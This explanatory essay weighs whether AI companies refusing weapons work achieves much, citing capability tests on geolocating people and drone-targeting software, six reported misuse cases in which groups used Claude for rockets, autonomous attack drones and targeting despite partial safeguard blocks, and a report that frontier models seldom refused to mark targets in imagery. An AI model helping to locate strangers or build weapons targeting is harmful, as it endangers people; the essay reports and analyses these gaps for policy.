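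Refusing a customer achieves something only if the customer can't get equally good help elsewhere. The best public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). In September the company gave its own models and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the same tests, some on finding people and others on writing software for weapons.

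In one test of finding people, the models had to say where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, without searching the web. In another, they had to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of posts, with a restricted search tool. In a third, they had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, using invented social-media posts from fictional protest movements. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to finish a typical task, which contained about 37,000 words and would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read.

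For the weapons tests, models wrote flight software for a simulated small drone and improved it over a fixed number of test flights. In the main test someone had already marked a vehicle in the first camera frame, and the software had to steer the drone into it. Anthropic varied the vehicle's movement, its colours and its surroundings across nine settings. Each model had five trials of twelve launches in every setting:

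9 × 5 × 12 = 540 launches

| Test | Best Claude model | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs, median error | 37 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating homes from posts, median error | 20 km | 31 km | 26 km |
| Hitting a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 m of a slow-moving target | 77% | Under half | 53% |

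Kimi K3 was close to the best Claude models at locating people from their posts, and GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, was about level with Sonnet 5. On the vehicle test, Kimi K3 hit about nine times in 540 launches and Claude Opus 5 about 108 times. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. Kimi K3's software also missed its destination by more than 100 metres whenever satellite navigation was jammed or falsified. A hosting company that refuses to help with drone software therefore withholds something its customer couldn't easily get from the open-weight model Anthropic tested, while one that refuses to help locate a stranger from their posts withholds much less.

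These figures need some caution because the flights were simulated, with graphics much simpler than reality, and Anthropic didn't measure how much the models would help an actual weapons team. It regards the results as a minimum because the models worked alone, without internet access or a human partner. The tests also provide little evidence about open-vocabulary perception, since the models wrote their own image-processing code and none used a trained detector. Anthropic sells hosted models and has an interest in drawing attention to open ones, but the results don't make it look good, because its own models were the most capable at the weapons tasks.

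### Six cases, and what monitoring missed

Hosting also lets a company look for misuse that has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, describes six cases involving conventional weapons from the previous nine months, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In every case, Anthropic closed the accounts it could link to the activity.

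The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used Claude in place of software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had already built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude.

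In one Russian case, a small freelance team set out to build a swarm of attack drones whose software could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team used a rented computer to train its own classifier on Ukrainian combat footage from the internet, with categories for "enemy" and "friendly". Closing the account ended Claude's help with the code but could not remove the classifier. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work.

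In China, someone whom Anthropic connects to military research institutes built software for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The same person ran a second model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not see it. Another Chinese user drafted a specification for a system to intercept torpedoes, and Anthropic could not find out who that user worked for. The remaining two cases involved research on foreign microwave weapons and a Russian buyer looking for parts with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found the buyer particularly hard to detect because each request, such as a price enquiry or a supplier search, looked routine.

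Anthropic could read the code as people wrote it, which is earlier warning than governments usually get. HUR learned about the V2U from drones that had already flown. But the six cases can't show what share of the weapons work on Claude the company finds, because nobody knows how much it misses. Banning an account may also stop its operator only briefly. In a separate case involving virus research, the operator was using Anthropic's models again within days.

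Anthropic responded with new classifiers, programs that screen requests for signs of weapons development. It expects them to make mistakes because civilian drones use the same engineering. Screening has to cover images as well as code. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) reports that frontier models seldom refused to mark targets in drone and satellite images, though it didn't test how accurately they marked them.

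### The case for letting defence firms in

GovAI's study of drone autonomy, from the same month, makes the opposing argument. The leading American companies keep their weights private, so a defence firm can't fine-tune their models on military data. Safeguards against misuse also get in the way when the firm uses these models to write code for military drones. The companies put little effort into versions small enough to run outside data centres, and they may not want their models in combat zones, where an enemy could steal the weights. Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, but the best ones are Chinese. GovAI concludes that the US military could end up choosing between Chinese models and weaker American ones.

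GovAI therefore recommends that developers consider "trusted access" programmes, which would let vetted defence firms use coding tools with fewer restrictions. It also suggests building models that run on limited hardware for military buyers. It acknowledges valid concerns about speeding up autonomous weapons, and asks companies to weigh them against the downsides of refusing. It agrees with Anthropic that developers should watch for adversaries using their coding tools to develop drones.

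How much this matters depends partly on which models a small drone can run onboard. GovAI expects armed forces to run their most capable models first on distant computers or a few large, expensive aircraft, while cheap drones get narrower abilities. Published measurements are consistent with that. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) reports that a model with 2 billion parameters needed 10.5 gigabytes of memory, which fits on Nvidia's 16-gigabyte Jetson Orin NX module.

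Speed is a tighter limit. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) describes tests on the same module, which weighs about 180 grams with its mounting board. A language model with half a billion parameters took about 0.77 seconds to answer, and one with 8 billion took more than 3.3 seconds. A truck moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 15 metres before the small model answered and more than 66 metres before the larger one did. Using a hosted model was even slower, because sending a single picture over the drone's radio took about 8 seconds.

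Network delay also limits what hosting companies can control. A small drone in a fast attack can't wait for an answer from a data centre, so a company that refuses weapons work mostly affects the engineers who write the drone's software beforehand. Some detectors, such as Mirage, are already small enough to run on the drone without a hosting service.

### Testing both positions

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that supports GovAI's view of who leads in open-weight models. The committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes with Chinese models on price and performance. But they drew heavily on evidence from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which don't make weapons but still had reasons to consider Chinese models. Cost and the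 freedom to customise explain much of the demand, and looser rules on weapons work would change neither.

Developers' restrictions are only one of the obstacles to military use of AI. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* found that the obstacles to wider use are significant and varied, and that drones still need substantial help from pilots. The Pentagon already has department-wide access to frontier models, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. That weakens the idea that American companies are shutting out their own military, though access to a hosted model doesn't give a drone maker weights to install on its drones.

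Licence terms for perception models already create the choice GovAI describes. SAM 3 is the more accurate detector, but a careful Western arms company might pick the largely Chinese Grounding DINO because its licence, unlike SAM 3's, allows military work. Meta could fix this with a written exception, as it did for Llama, without giving any foreign army something it can't already download. American developers publish other open models that can locate objects, such as Molmo 3.

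The case for refusing weapons work on hosted models is strongest while those models are well ahead of open-weight ones, and that lead may not last. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If drone software follows the same pattern, refusals would delay weapons work by months. That delay could still hinder a group like the one in Yemen, which needed help debugging a rocket in a particular week.

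A company can give vetted firms access and keep its ban for everyone else. Ukraine already checks the owners of companies that want to train on its footage, and a hosting company could run similar checks. Anything an American defence firm then built for a weapon would probably be on a control list, so the firm would need a licence to export it. The difficulty is deciding what the vetted firms may ask for. A company might agree to help a military drone fly home when its navigation is jammed but refuse to help one pick out people. It would have to set that limit itself, because governments have not yet agreed on one.
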